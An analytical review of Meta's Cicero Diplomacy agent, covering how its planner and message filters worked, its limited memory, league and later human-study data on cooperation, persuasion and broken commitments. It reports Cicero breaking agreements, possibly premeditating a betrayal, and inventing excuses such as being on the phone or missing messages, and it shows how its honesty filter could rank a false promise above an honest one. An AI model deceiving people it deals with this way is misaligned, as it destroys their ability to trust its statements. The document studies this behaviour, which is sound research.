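$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i)$$

with λ at 0.003. The second term slightly favours moves that a human would probably make after the same conversations.

That move becomes Cicero's half of the intent for its next message. The other half is a move for England, chosen from those that England might plausibly make and people might plausibly discuss at that point. Cicero picks the one that would give Cicero the highest expected score. The dialogue model then writes a message to fit both moves. Cicero recalculates its intents after each message it sends or receives, except where it takes shortcuts to reply within 15 to 30 seconds in blitz games. When the turn ends, it plays the move it chose most recently.

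Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the loop with a position where Cicero, as France, is fighting England and sends the message, "Do you want to call this fight off?" If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85% confidence that the English fleet will leave the Channel. It withdraws its own fleet and starts moving armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and strikes at Edinburgh. In a third version, England agrees only if France also vacates Kiel and Holland. Cicero pulls back the fleet but keeps its armies in place, since leaving would expose it too much.

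All three replies to Cicero's messages changed what it did, but the orders they changed were for the turn in progress. Cicero could address whether the truce would still hold two years later only through its estimate of the final score.

### Where the future came in

That estimate comes from the value function, which Cicero applies to the board that each candidate set of orders would produce. A move that gains a centre now but leaves Paris open to attack next year can therefore score lower than a more cautious one.

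The value function takes the current and previous boards, recent orders, and facts such as the season and year as input, but not the messages. Bakhtin and colleagues left conversations out of its self-play training because simulating them would have required an enormous amount of computation.

The intents behind Cicero's messages also covered later turns. The main paper describes an intent as covering the current turn and "several future turns". The supplement specifies that an intent runs through the next movement turn, with any retreats and builds in between. A message in spring 1902 could reflect moves for the fall, and a message in the fall could reflect the winter builds and the moves for spring 1903.

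To save time, Cicero planned only the first part of that sequence and left the later moves to a model that imitated people. Bakhtin and colleagues add that choosing the best future moves mattered less because the future board was so uncertain. This approach is sensible for picking good orders but less helpful for making promises, since Cicero could promise to support England next spring without checking whether that would be a good idea.

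### Two promises about Belgium

Suppose Cicero, playing France, is choosing between two messages to England in fall 1901. The first reads, "Support me into Belgium and I'll help you against Germany next year, but I need to keep Belgium." The second reads, "Support me into Belgium and you can have it in the spring." France has no good reason to give Belgium away, so the second promise is likely to cause a quarrel.

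Cicero's value-based filter is meant to catch messages that would hurt its position. The filter adds each draft message to the conversation, updates the anchor policy and runs piKL to predict the recipient's response. The draft's value is the score Cicero can expect from making its intended move against that response.

Say France can expect a final score of 20% if it takes Belgium and 16% if it fails. If Cicero predicts an 80% chance of English support after either message, both have the same value:

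0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 16% = 19.2%

By 1902, England might join France against Germany if France had sent the honest message, or attack Brest if it had sent the false one. France might go on to average 24% in the first case and 14% in the second. The calculation includes neither figure, because the units stand in the same places at the end of 1901 whichever message France sent, so the value function gives the same estimate for both.

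The filter could even rank the false promise above the honest message. If the chance of support were 95% with the offer of Belgium but only 70% with the honest message, their values would be 19.8% and 18.8%. In the league, Cicero sampled eight drafts and applied the filter if the best and worst values differed by at least 0.7 percentage points or by a factor of at least 1.1. It then dropped the three lowest-scoring drafts, which could include the honest message, and chose at random among the rest.

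The filter for messages that contradicted the intent checked them only against Cicero's own move for the current turn, so a false promise about next spring could pass. The dialogue model might still avoid writing it, because the imitated moves for the spring would probably keep a French army in Belgium. That would result from the model's training, though, not from any calculation about England's trust.

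The value filter improved Cicero's messages. It came into play about 15% of the time, and when experts preferred one message of a pair, they chose the one the filter had kept 62% of the time. In the *Noam Brown* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brown explained that the team estimated how a person would respond to a message before Cicero sent it. He also mentioned trying to filter out lies, with the agent's long-run performance in mind. A general habit of honesty can protect a relationship for years, but Meta's researchers were the ones considering the long run. Cicero didn't estimate how much it would be harmed by losing a particular ally's trust over a particular message.

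Bakhtin and colleagues concede at the end of the *Science* paper that Cicero reasoned about dialogue "purely in terms of players' actions for the current turn". They suggest that modelling how dialogue affects relationships over a whole game might let Cicero use dialogue more strategically. They also concede that because intents were lists of moves, Cicero had little control over when to ask a question, reveal information or explain itself. During development they considered intents that specified a tone or another player's moves, but these were harder to attach to the human messages and harder for the planner to select.

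In the same discussion, they describe Cicero as "building an alliance through discussion of a longer-term strategy". This is the Lepanto conversation, in which Italy asks for help in 1902 and Cicero agrees. Both statements can be true. Cicero discussed a longer-term strategy, but the conversation evidently took place in fall 1901, so any moves it considered for 1902 came from the imitation model, and it agreed without planning how, or whether, it would help.

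Sources disagree about whether Cicero lied. *AI Deception* describes a game in which Cicero, as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised to defend England there, and then told Germany that it was ready. The survey calls this premeditated. Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, had maintained that its messages matched its plans at the time but that it sometimes changed its mind. The LessWrong essay *we need to talk about cicero* grants that Cicero might have changed its plan between each pair of messages, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception, since England was misled either way.

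The essay has a point about how such behaviour should count, but the episode is weak evidence of planning. It concerns a single attack, and Cicero could have produced it without looking past the current turn. Cicero's value filter favoured messages that drew a useful response, and its check for contradictions caught only 65% of the mismatches in a test with 20 known mismatches between message and intent. A betrayal prepared over several game years would be much stronger evidence of long-term messaging.

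### Could Cicero build an alliance without planning one?

People often keep up friendships without calculating what they will gain, and an agent might do the same. Several things could have made Cicero behave like a long-term ally even though it never planned to be one.

Cicero's predictions depended partly on what had happened earlier in the game. If Italy and Cicero had cooperated for a year and were still exchanging friendly messages, the anchor policy would probably predict that Italy would cooperate again. Cicero would then have less need to guard the border and could send its armies elsewhere, which would give Italy less reason to worry. Two players can stay allied for a long time this way, because each turn's cooperation makes the next more likely.

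Cicero had little incentive to keep a promise once a stab became profitable, because the bonus for acting as a human would after the same conversations was small. If the anchor policy made keeping a promise nine times as likely as a particular stab, the bonus was worth 0.003 × log 9, or about 0.7 percentage points of final score. At 99 times as likely, it was worth 1.4 points. A single centre can easily be worth more. In the earlier example of a final position, England's score would rise by 4.6 points if it took a seventh centre from Italy. Cicero would therefore usually have chosen a stab that its value function rated even two points better, however friendly the conversation had been.

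But the value function would not rate every stab that highly, because it also reflected how people tend to cooperate. The human games Meta used in training included the effects of private agreements, such as two neighbours attacking a third together, even though the value function did not take the agreements themselves as input. Bakhtin and colleagues tested whether this mattered by pitting one agent against six that coordinated their moves. The single agent scored 55% with Cicero's value function and 47% with one trained on the assumption that players act independently.

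The value function could reflect that a country surrounded by likely partners has good prospects, or that attacking a neighbour this turn tends to start a war. But these are averages over the games it learned from. If the board and recent orders are the same, it gives the same estimate whether Italy has promised to stand by France to the end or is furious about a lie, even though such differences make up much of a relationship.

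Cicero's messages could also help build an alliance by imitating people who did think ahead. Good players propose long alliances early because these often benefit them, and Meta set the dialogue model to imitate players from roughly the top fifth by rating, so its messages could reflect some of their foresight. For its opening messages, Cicero also had examples written by Diplomacy experts to match in style. In one example, Austria describes its partnership with Turkey as "an extremely underrated alliance" and asks whether Turkey would like to try it "this game". In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of opening messages, people preferred the version that used the expert examples in 73% of cases.

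An invitation like that can start a real alliance. The person who receives it may plan around it for the next four years, remind Cicero of it each spring, and pass up chances to attack. Those reminders would enter the conversation and make Cicero's replies more cooperative, so the alliance would last even though only the human had planned it.

Planned and imitated relationship-building can therefore produce the same messages, but they should lead to different behaviour in unusual situations. A player who planned ahead and expected to need Italy badly in 1905 might give it a centre in 1902 to keep its goodwill. Cicero would do so only if the gift looked good on the board or if humans in similar positions had tended to make it. Meta claimed that Cicero could foresee needing a particular player and set out to win their favour. That requires planning ahead, and no part of Cicero's design planned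 its messages that way.

It is hard to tell from a conversation alone whether Cicero was planning beyond the current turn. In No Priors' *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*, Brown described a player who was nervous about Cicero's units near the border. Cicero replied that it understood, promised not to attack, and said it was going the other way, which was its plan at the time. Brown found the message strikingly empathetic. It may well have built trust, but a neighbour who feels safe is also less likely to attack this turn, a benefit Cicero could calculate. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* concluded in 2024 that mastering Diplomacy would take a system that could communicate about alliances as well as tactics and use communication to persuade.

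### How much of a game could Cicero remember?

An agent can't respond to an old promise that is no longer in its input. Cicero's dialogue model and the model behind its anchor policy were both limited to 2,048 tokens. In the league, Cicero sent and received about 19 messages a turn. If each message took up 25 tokens, including the names of the sender and recipient, four turns of conversation would nearly fill that space, even without the board. So by 1904, most of what people told Cicero in 1901 was probably no longer in its input.

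The dialogue model's input also included few past orders. Bakhtin and colleagues print an example of the input for fall 1902, and the only earlier orders in it are from spring 1902. If Italy had stabbed Cicero in 1902, the only traces Cicero could have had of the attack two years later were the positions of the units and any complaint someone had repeated since. Its human opponents could try to remember, and they could reread their old messages on webDiplomacy.

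This matters more in longer games. If Cicero exchanged 100 messages a turn, at the same 25 tokens each, a single turn would take 2,500 tokens and no longer fit in its input. By the end of a negotiation, the input might no longer include what an ally had asked for at the beginning. A larger input would fix that, and it would help the anchor policy predict which neighbours still held a grudge. To avoid causing grudges, Cicero would also have to estimate how a message would change a neighbour's behaviour in later years, and weigh that effect before sending it.

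## What do the league records show about cooperation with humans?

An agent that doesn't plan alliances may still cooperate well, and the orders from the league games offer some evidence of how well Cicero did. The best published measure counts cross-player support, in which one player's unit backs another player's unit. By that count, Cicero coordinated with people more often than an agent that ignores messages would have, but less often than the human players did.

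### Counting support between players

Bakhtin and colleagues counted these orders in the 40 games. They also worked out which orders two alternatives would have given in Cicero's place. One was Cicero itself at the start of each turn, before anyone had written. The other was a version of Diplodocus, the no-press agent. The averages per game were:

| Orders | Supports for others' units | Supports for others' moves | Coordinated | Effective |
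|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, as played | 6.9 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Cicero, before the turn's talk | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Diplodocus | 7.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

If England's fleet supports the French move from Burgundy to Belgium and France orders that move, the support is coordinated. If France keeps its army at home, England has still supported a move, but the players haven't coordinated. A support is effective if the turn would have ended differently if the supporting unit had held its position instead. The first two columns count only support a player gave, while the last two also count support the player received, so dividing the later figures by the earlier ones doesn't give a success rate.

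Over 40 games, Cicero had 104 coordinated supports. The orders it had chosen before each turn's conversation would have produced 83, and Diplodocus's orders would have produced 63. So talking during the same turn added about one coordinated support every two games.

Diplodocus gave the most support to other players' units, but about half of it went to units that weren't moving. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, includes one that suggests why. Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who helped develop Cicero, was playing Austria in a no-press game when Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of his home centres. It then repeatedly supported his units in place, which had no tactical purpose, and he took this as an offer to work together. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly open, Diplodocus immediately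 launched what he calls "a crippling attack", although a count of its supports up to that turn would have suggested a promising partnership.

### What one turn's talk changed

Bakhtin and colleagues compare Cicero's orders before and after talking with the orders people actually gave. Both comparisons use the same board, history and human orders, so only Cicero's orders differ. If Cicero, as England, first plans to sail into the Channel and then agrees to support France into Belgium, that support appears only in the count of orders after talking.

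But the comparison leaves out much of how Cicero's messages affected other players' orders. Suppose Cicero plans from the start to support France into Belgium and writes to suggest the attack, and France agrees and moves. The support counts as coordinated in both rows because Cicero's plan never changed, even though France might not have attacked without the message. The extra 0.5 supports a game could therefore understate the value of a turn's conversation.

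It also can't measure trust built up over earlier turns. If Cicero and France have worked together since 1901, Cicero may expect French help in 1904 before either sends a message that turn. Its first orders will already reflect the partnership, so the benefit appears in both rows and cancels out. Some of that benefit may appear in the difference between Cicero's first orders and those of Diplodocus, since only Cicero could draw on earlier conversations. But the two agents also differ in how they were trained and how they choose moves, so the difference can't be attributed to trust.

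Bakhtin and colleagues have no equivalent figure for people, because they couldn't ask the players for their orders before each conversation. Human players had 35% more coordinated supports than Cicero. They may have gained more coordination from each turn's conversations or begun each turn with stronger partnerships. The second explanation matters more for claims about alliances, but we can't distinguish the two from these averages.

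The gap is probably real, though Bakhtin and colleagues give no margin of error. If every coordinated support were an independent event, Cicero's 104 would have a margin of about 20 either way, giving a range of 2.1 to 3.1 a game, below the human average of 3.5. However, allies tend to support each other several times in a row, so the true margin is wider. Cicero's high scores also suggest that it usually had more units than its opponents, and therefore more chances to help someone. But players often join forces against a leader, so its success may have left it with fewer partners.

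These figures fit poorly with the claim in Meta's 2022 announcement that people often favoured working with Cicero over other humans. Averaged over its six opponents, Cicero had 0.43 coordinated supports per opponent per game, compared with 0.59 for the human players. If people had generally preferred Cicero as a partner, its figure should have been the higher one. This is only an indirect test, because the totals combine help given with help received. Bakhtin and colleagues could test the claim directly by counting only the support that people gave and comparing how much went to Cicero with how much went to each human.

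Support is also only one kind of cooperation. If France and England agree to keep their fleets out of the Channel and do so until 1908, both benefit from a long peace without ever supporting each other's units. Cicero could have been better or worse at this kind of agreement than the table suggests.

### Did more talk make better partners?

In simulated blitz games against imitation agents, Cicero scored 50.4% when it was talkative and 13.7% when it was silent. These games are the closest thing to an experiment on talking, because the league games never included a silent Cicero.

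Most of that gap seems unrelated to good negotiating. An imitation agent, which doesn't plan its moves, rose from an equal share of 14.3% to 23.6% when it was given the same sending rules. The talkative Cicero did just as well, at 52.0%, with its filters off and its messages no longer tied to its planned moves. Diplodocus, which has excellent tactics but can't send messages, scored only 11.3%.

Bakhtin and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between each agent's score and the number of messages it sent. They attributed this to the imitation agents' tendency to treat frequent friendly messages as friendship, regardless of what the messages said. They warn that tests against such agents may be unreliable for judging changes to an agent's dialogue.

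Writing more did much less to win over copies of Cicero. The sending rules barely helped Cicero against them, and raised the imitation agent's score only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Conversation still had some value in these games, though. A version of Cicero that sent no messages and ignored the ones it received scored 10.5%, too far below an equal share to be due to chance. Since the researchers removed both abilities at once, the loss could have come from not speaking, not listening, or both.

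The league players, who were humans rather than imitation agents or copies of Cicero, kept writing to it. In a chart of 17 league games, Bakhtin and colleagues show that Cicero generally sent and received similar numbers of messages in each game year. If most people had lost interest in Cicero halfway through a game, its messages should have begun to outnumber theirs.

However, the chart adds all six opponents together, so the totals might look the same whether Cicero favoured one neighbour for eight years or a different one each spring. Its longer messages in 1901 and 1902 aren't clear evidence of relationship-building either, because Meta had given it expert-written openings to imitate. A separate count for each pair of players would show who was still talking to whom in 1907.

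### Stories from Cicero's own team

The best-known case of Cicero making an ally is the Lepanto conversation, in which it promises Italy help for 1902. Bakhtin and colleagues print a second conversation beside it, in which Cicero, as France, tells Turkey that it will cooperate but needs Tunis for now. Turkey wants Tunis too, and Cicero suggests Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey calls those targets impossible, Cicero lays out a sea route that would let Turkey take Rome in the fall, and Turkey replies, "hm, you're right".

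This is better evidence of persuasion than a friendly opening message, because the other player first refuses and Cicero answers the objection with a specific plan. But like the Lepanto conversation, it comes from a test game against one of the authors. Meta AI's *Cicero AI negotiates, persuades and cooperates with people* describes another exchange, from a demonstration game, in which Cicero asked one player for immediate support while urging another to consider an alliance later. All three examples show that Cicero could talk about future cooperation, but none shows what the two players did in the years that followed.

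Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero often stopped writing to a player it was about to stab, or one whose counter-proposal it would not accept. On the next turn, if it was still trying to work with a player it had annoyed, it often apologised for not seeing their message in time and said it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often accepted this and kept cooperating, with Cicero now in a stronger position. The excuse worked less well when Cicero repeated it to the same player.

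If this happened often, it is the most interesting evidence available on how Cicero repaired relationships. Five-minute turns would have made the excuse easy to believe, since people miss messages while handling six conversations. It may sometimes have been true, because Cicero couldn't answer a message that arrived in the last few seconds. But Zijlstra gives no numbers and doesn't say whether he saw this in the league or in games during development. He was also recalling games from 2022 in a paper dated August 2026.

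He attributes the silences to the filter for strategically harmful messages, which he says rejected all of Cicero's drafts because they were honest about its plans. This doesn't quite match the supplement, where that filter dropped three drafts out of eight. Other filters may have removed the rest, or he may be remembering an earlier version.

Meta left conversations out of Cicero's reinforcement learning, the part of its training that used trial and error in pursuit of a reward. Cicero therefore probably didn't learn its strategy of silences and excuses that way, although Dharna and colleagues say it did. By Zijlstra's own account, the silence came from a filter Meta had built, and the apology probably came from imitating people who had apologised in the same way. Together they could still repair a relationship.

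### The dispute over betrayal

Critics have used the game records to argue that Cicero planned its betrayals. The main case in the survey *AI Deception* is the North Sea episode from game 438141, which Cicero won as France with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. *AI Deception* argues that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it had already planned the attack with Germany when it promised to defend England.

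The order of events suggests that reading but doesn't prove it. As *we need to talk about cicero* concedes, Cicero could have dropped the German plan before writing to England and returned to it afterwards. In that case, even its message to Germany that "England thinks I'm supporting him" could refer to a plan it had just abandoned.

Another possibility is that Cicero had two incompatible plans at once, without having changed its mind or planned to deceive England. In the league, each conversation had its own machine, so the one writing to England could have been using an older plan than the one writing to Germany.

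Cicero also couldn't plan properly for this kind of promise. It offered to defend England if anyone invaded, but an intent listed only moves for Cicero and the player it was writing to, and couldn't include a condition such as "if Germany attacks". The dialogue model could therefore make a conditional promise without the planner having evaluated whether to keep it.

To settle what happened, researchers would need to know the intent behind each message and when Cicero calculated it. If Cicero already planned to help Germany when it reassured England, the claim that its messages matched its plans is false in this case. If it planned to defend England at that moment, the claim is true, but England gets very little protection from a message that matches Cicero's plans only when it is sent.

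Cicero's developers addressed the general charge of deception in December 2022, eight months before *AI Deception* appeared. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, they wrote as MetaAI_Official that Cicero might change its mind about its moves but "does not intentionally lie", and that the best players rarely lie because lying destroys trust. Given the date, they were not responding to the survey's specific charge about game 438141.

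The survey also takes Cicero's training on a "truthful" subset of human games as a sign of how hard Meta tried to make it honest. According to the supplement by Bakhtin and colleagues, this step was quite limited. They estimated how likely each turn was to be followed by a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns most likely to draw one. They did this for the model that labelled human messages with planned moves, so that the labels would fit the messages better. The dialogue model still learned from the full collection of messages, including the lies.

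*AI Deception* describes other broken agreements. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of units, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, broke a non-aggression pact with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to make gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. Cicero's dialogue model received no record of the calculations behind past moves, so it could only write what a person might plausibly say in that position.

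In the survey's oddest example, Cicero had been down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Cicero's honesty checks compared messages with planned moves, so they couldn't test this claim or its apology for supposedly not seeing a message.

The attack on Russia is enough by itself to show that Cicero didn't always keep its agreements. Mike Lewis's statement that it would "never intentionally backstab" is harder to test, because the transcripts record what Cicero wrote and ordered but not what it was planning at the time.

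Readers would need to know how many alliances Cicero kept to judge the claim in *AI Deception* that it "systematically betrayed its allies", and how many lies it told to judge Meta's description of it as "largely honest". *AI Deception* quotes a handful of exchanges, while Cicero sent 5,277 messages in the league. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* later measured deception and persuasion across whole games. According to a summary by USC Information Sciences Institute, *Deception, Persuasion and AI*, it found that Cicero was less deceptive and less persuasive than humans.

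### What nobody counted

Neither Meta nor its critics reported how long Cicero's alliances lasted. Researchers could define an alliance as a period in which two players help each other at least once a year and never attack each other. They would have to treat alliances still intact at the end of 1908 separately, since nobody knows how much longer those would have lasted. They would also need to look for joint attacks and agreed borders to avoid missing allies who seldom exchange support.

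No one measured how well Cicero recovered after a stab. The records could show how many turns passed before the two players cooperated again, if they ever did. That would also test Zijlstra's recollection. If he is right, people should have cooperated with Cicero again more often after its first excuse than after its second.

Promises that extend beyond the current turn are harder to count because someone has to read the messages and decide what each player committed to. They would be the most revealing measure for Cicero, which planned its moves for the current turn but relied on an imitation model for later ones. It should therefore have kept promises about the current turn's orders much more reliably than promises about next year's. If it kept both equally well, imitation contributed more to maintaining its alliances than its design would suggest. Meta's method for spotting likely complaints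 could help find broken promises, but it would miss those that players didn't notice or were too busy to mention.

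## What changed with ten-minute turns and players who knew an AI was present?

Cicero kept winning when people had twice as long to negotiate each turn and knew that some of their opponents were AI agents, but its messages were less impressive. People followed its suggestions about half as often as each other's and were twice as likely to suspect it of lying, although it seems to have kept its word about as well as they did.

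These results come from 24 games that researchers at four universities ran for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums, including Discord and Reddit, and paid them at least $70 a game. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero played the remaining countries. Across all the games, humans filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The researchers told the players beforehand that a computer was playing and asked them to guess which other countries were played by humans.

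Each negotiation turn lasted ten minutes, compared with five in the 2022 league, but games usually ended after 14 turns, one game year earlier than in the league. Players therefore had 140 minutes to negotiate instead of 80, but two fewer turns in which to keep or break a promise. The researchers still call these blitz games and suggest that fifteen-minute turns might improve communication.

The extra time didn't lead to longer conversations with Cicero. With two to four humans in each game, the games must have included between 262 and 282 human-Cicero pairs. These pairs exchanged about 12,100 messages, or roughly 45 per pair. In the league, Cicero and its average opponent exchanged nearly 50 messages over a slightly longer game, so the rate was about three messages a turn in both studies.

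One reason may be the extra work the researchers gave players. They had to enter their planned moves before they could start talking, and they had to label every message they sent as true, false or neutral and every message they received as true or false, about 17 labels a turn. Some players may also not have wanted to chat with a program. The study provides little evidence about how Cicero copes with long negotiations, because most of its conversations with people were still short.

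### How the researchers measured persuasion and broken promises

Suppose England plans to sail its North Sea fleet into the Channel and enters that order before the talking starts. France then asks England to support a French attack on Belgium, and England agrees. France has persuaded England if England's final orders include the support, but England has broken a commitment if the fleet sails into the Channel anyway.

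The researchers counted a persuasion whenever a player's final orders included a move that someone had suggested and that was missing from the player's original plan. For humans, the plan was the orders they entered before the conversation, while for Cicero it was the intent behind its messages. They counted a broken commitment whenever a player promised or agreed to make a move and then left it out of the final orders, even if the player had honestly changed their mind.

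To find the promised moves, the researchers trained a program to convert messages into Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a format that records who does what to whom. Annotators first did this by hand for 8,878 pieces of text from earlier games. About half contained no move, and most of the others left something out, such as which unit would move. The program scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with the human annotations.

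Experts then checked a sample of 4,792 messages and found 28 broken commitments, of which the program had caught 20. It had also flagged 19 messages that the experts considered honest. Its precision was therefore 0.51 and its recall 0.71. In one false alarm, Italy promised to retreat from Serbia to Budapest if an attack drove its unit out, and the program interpreted this as a promise to move to Serbia. The program detected persuasion with higher precision (0.81) and similar recall (0.72).

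The program also looked back only one message when it interpreted a reply, so it could miss an agreement that took several messages to reach. In one conversation, France and Germany agreed to keep their units out of the border region, including the Ruhr, and then discussed other moves. Germany later moved into the Ruhr. The program couldn't detect deception about an alliance either. For example, a human playing Italy lied to Cicero, which was playing Turkey, about being open to working together against Austria, but he hadn't promised a particular move.

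The persuasion measure has a similar gap. If England has supported France for three turns and enters the next support order before France writes, the program records no persuasion because nobody changed a plan. A trusted ally can therefore look less persuasive than a stranger with a good one-turn offer. Both measures cover coordination within one turn but don't follow an alliance over many turns.

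### What happened when Cicero talked to people

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Detected broken commitments | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to humans | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 10.9% |
| Humans to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Humans to humans | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.57%) | 7.0% |

Both humans and Cicero tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages. At that rate, Cicero tried to persuade humans roughly 560 times, and humans tried to persuade each other about 180 times. The gap between 10.9% and 21.1% is unlikely to be due to chance, although attempts by the same player aren't fully independent.

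Cicero partly made up for this by asking more often. It changed humans' orders about 60 times, while humans changed Cicero's about 35 times. This fits with what Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told USC Information Sciences Institute, which was that Cicero "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying".

The finding that Cicero broke fewer commitments depends on dividing by the number of messages. Cicero sent humans about a third more messages than they sent back, and many Diplomacy messages contain no promises. In the same human–Cicero pairs, the raw counts were 53 broken commitments by Cicero and 63 by humans. Cicero was roughly as reliable as its human partners by this measure, and because the detector is wrong about half the time, the small difference is not good evidence that it was more reliable.

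May was harsher about its messages. "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage," he said, adding that the messages didn't reflect what Cicero was doing. The low count of broken commitments doesn't fit his criticism well, at least for explicit promises about the current turn. The criticism may apply better to statements about friendship and long-term plans, which the detector couldn't check.

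Players labelled Cicero's messages as lies about twice as often as those from other humans (14.4% compared with 7.1%). But they were very bad at spotting lies. Humans sent each other 45 messages that the senders labelled as lies, and the recipients identified five of them. The recipients also suspected 157 messages that the senders hadn't labelled as lies.

Even the senders' own labels don't reliably show which messages were lies. In a sample of 1,611 messages sent by humans, players marked 75 as lies and experts marked 16, with only three in common. One player, as France, agreed to keep Burgundy clear, labelled the promise as true, and moved there anyway. He may have meant it when he wrote it. Mike Lewis defended Cicero's broken promises in the same way.

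Humans lied more to Cicero than to each other. The published rates are 3.7% and 0.6%, but both are shares of all the messages humans sent, most of which went to Cicero. As shares of the messages each group received, the rates are 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for humans, still a clear difference. The researchers suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold grudges, which would have been a reasonable guess because old messages soon dropped out of its input.

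In a survey after the games, 52% of the 42 respondents disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, while 31% disagreed that they had been able to with the other players. Only 17% agreed that the AIs communicated transparently, while 45% agreed that humans did. An alliance depends on what each player believes about the other, so these answers count against Cicero as an ally even if it kept most of its promises.

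### Could people spot Cicero?

At the end of the first turn, players' guesses about who was an AI had an average F-score of 0.58. This score combines the share of AIs a player identified with the share of the player's accusations that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. By the end of the game, the average had risen to 0.81. Among people playing with Cicero for the first time, it was 0.77. The researchers conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know such agents exist.

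Players' scores improved during the games, which is good evidence that they learned to recognise Cicero. The final score is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of each person's opponents were Ciceros. If the score measures how well players detected AIs, a player who called all six opponents AIs would average between 0.76 and 0.81. Detection would be much harder in a game with one Cicero and six humans, as in the league, where nobody had been warned that an AI was playing.

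### How strong was the winning record?

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats, so if all players had been equally good, it would have won about 14 games, with roughly a 1% chance of winning 20 or more. Cicero won in about one of every five seats it played, and humans in about one of every seventeen. With the seven countries weighted equally, Cicero finished with an average of 6.0 supply centres and humans with 3.3.

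The gap varied a lot by country. As Austria, humans ended with 1.0 centres on average and Cicero with 7.9. As Italy, they were almost even, at 3.9 and 4.1. The countries weren't evenly shared out, but this probably favoured the humans if it favoured anyone, because the country they played most often, 14 times, was France, their best.

So Cicero's strength didn't depend on surprise or on the five-minute limit. People who knew about it could have ganged up on it, as some players tried to do in Meta's no-press experiments, but that was difficult because each game had three to five Ciceros. In a game with five, the two humans would have been outnumbered even if they worked together.

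### Did Cicero need its messages?

The researchers also ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven countries, again with 14 ten-minute turns. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four were silent. The three wrote normally in 60 games. In another 60, only their messages about game actions got through, and in the last 60, the three sent random messages from old human games. Those messages matched the country and year but usually had nothing to do with the position.

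Messages about game actions had the largest estimated effect, but they added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), so the true effect could be zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres (interval 2.0 to 3.6). The researchers take this as support for their view that tactics drive Cicero's results.

But 180 games weren't enough to rule out an extra 0.9 centres, which would matter in a game where the average player has fewer than five. Each talking copy also had only two partners who could answer, and they might be at opposite ends of the map. If the three talkers were England, Turkey and Italy, England would have had little use for either of the others in the opening years.

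Most importantly, copies of Cicero adopted only 7% of each other's suggestions in the games with humans, so even excellent messages to Cicero might not have achieved much. In Meta's simulations, a Cicero cut off from messages did badly against six copies. That is compatible with the 7% figure, because those six could all coordinate without the seventh. Neither set of games measures how much Cicero's messages helped it against people.

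### Does strategy win without talk?

The University of Maryland, where several of the researchers work, attributes Cicero's wins to "superhuman strategy, not superhuman communication" on its project page for the study. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a paper about testing language models on the game, goes further, suggesting that specialised training in communication may matter less than people had thought.

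The Maryland summary is well supported. Cicero won most of its games while persuading people about half as often as they persuaded each other, so better negotiation can't explain those wins. Its messages may still have helped, because an agent that never wrote to anyone might find all its neighbours allied against it, and even a mediocre negotiator could avoid that. Cicero could send messages in every game against humans, so the study never measured how it would do without them.

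Comparing the 24 games with the league doesn't solve this, because too much changed at once. Disclosure could explain part of Cicero's poor record of persuasion, since players who doubt that an AI will keep its promises may refuse a good offer they would accept from a person. The researchers asked players throughout the game to guess who was an AI. Those guesses could show whether Cicero persuaded people more often when they thought it was human, which would help separate the quality of its messages from its reputation.

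The number of Ciceros also changed the conversations. In an average game, each Cicero sent about 40 messages to each other Cicero but only about 26 to each human, partly because copies of Cicero answer each other quickly and partly because humans were more likely to be eliminated early. A person might therefore face several neighbours who talked mostly to each other, which never happened in the league.

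The longer turns may have helped people check their orders, but the extra labelling took up some of that time. Cicero still won, which shows that its strong play survived the combination of disclosure, more time and different opponents. If it had won less often, it would have been impossible to tell which of these changes was responsible.

Evidence from human games also suggests that negotiation is correlated with success. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight kinds of negotiation in games from webDiplomacy. All eight were more common in years when a player gained supply centres. The strongest correlation was 0.24, for discussing moves, followed by 0.20 for building rapport. Eventual winners also negotiated more than losers with the same number of centres.

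These correlations are modest, and the causation could run in either direction, because a player who is gaining ground has more allies to write to and more moves to discuss. Still, they are a reason not to generalise from Cicero to Diplomacy as a whole. An agent with exceptional tactics can succeed despite weak communication, but two evenly matched humans may not be able to.

In the appendix to *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, the researchers planned a better test: five to ten more games with humans in which Cicero could send only messages about moves, with everything else unchanged. If Cicero won just as often, its friendlier messages probably weren't helping much. But ten games would be too few to detect anything but a large drop in wins, and the test would also need some games in which Cicero sent no messages.

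### Later studies with Cicero

In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, the same group (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) ran 12 more games with ten-minute turns and gave the human players advice from Cicero. On each turn, they randomly assigned each person to see suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither.

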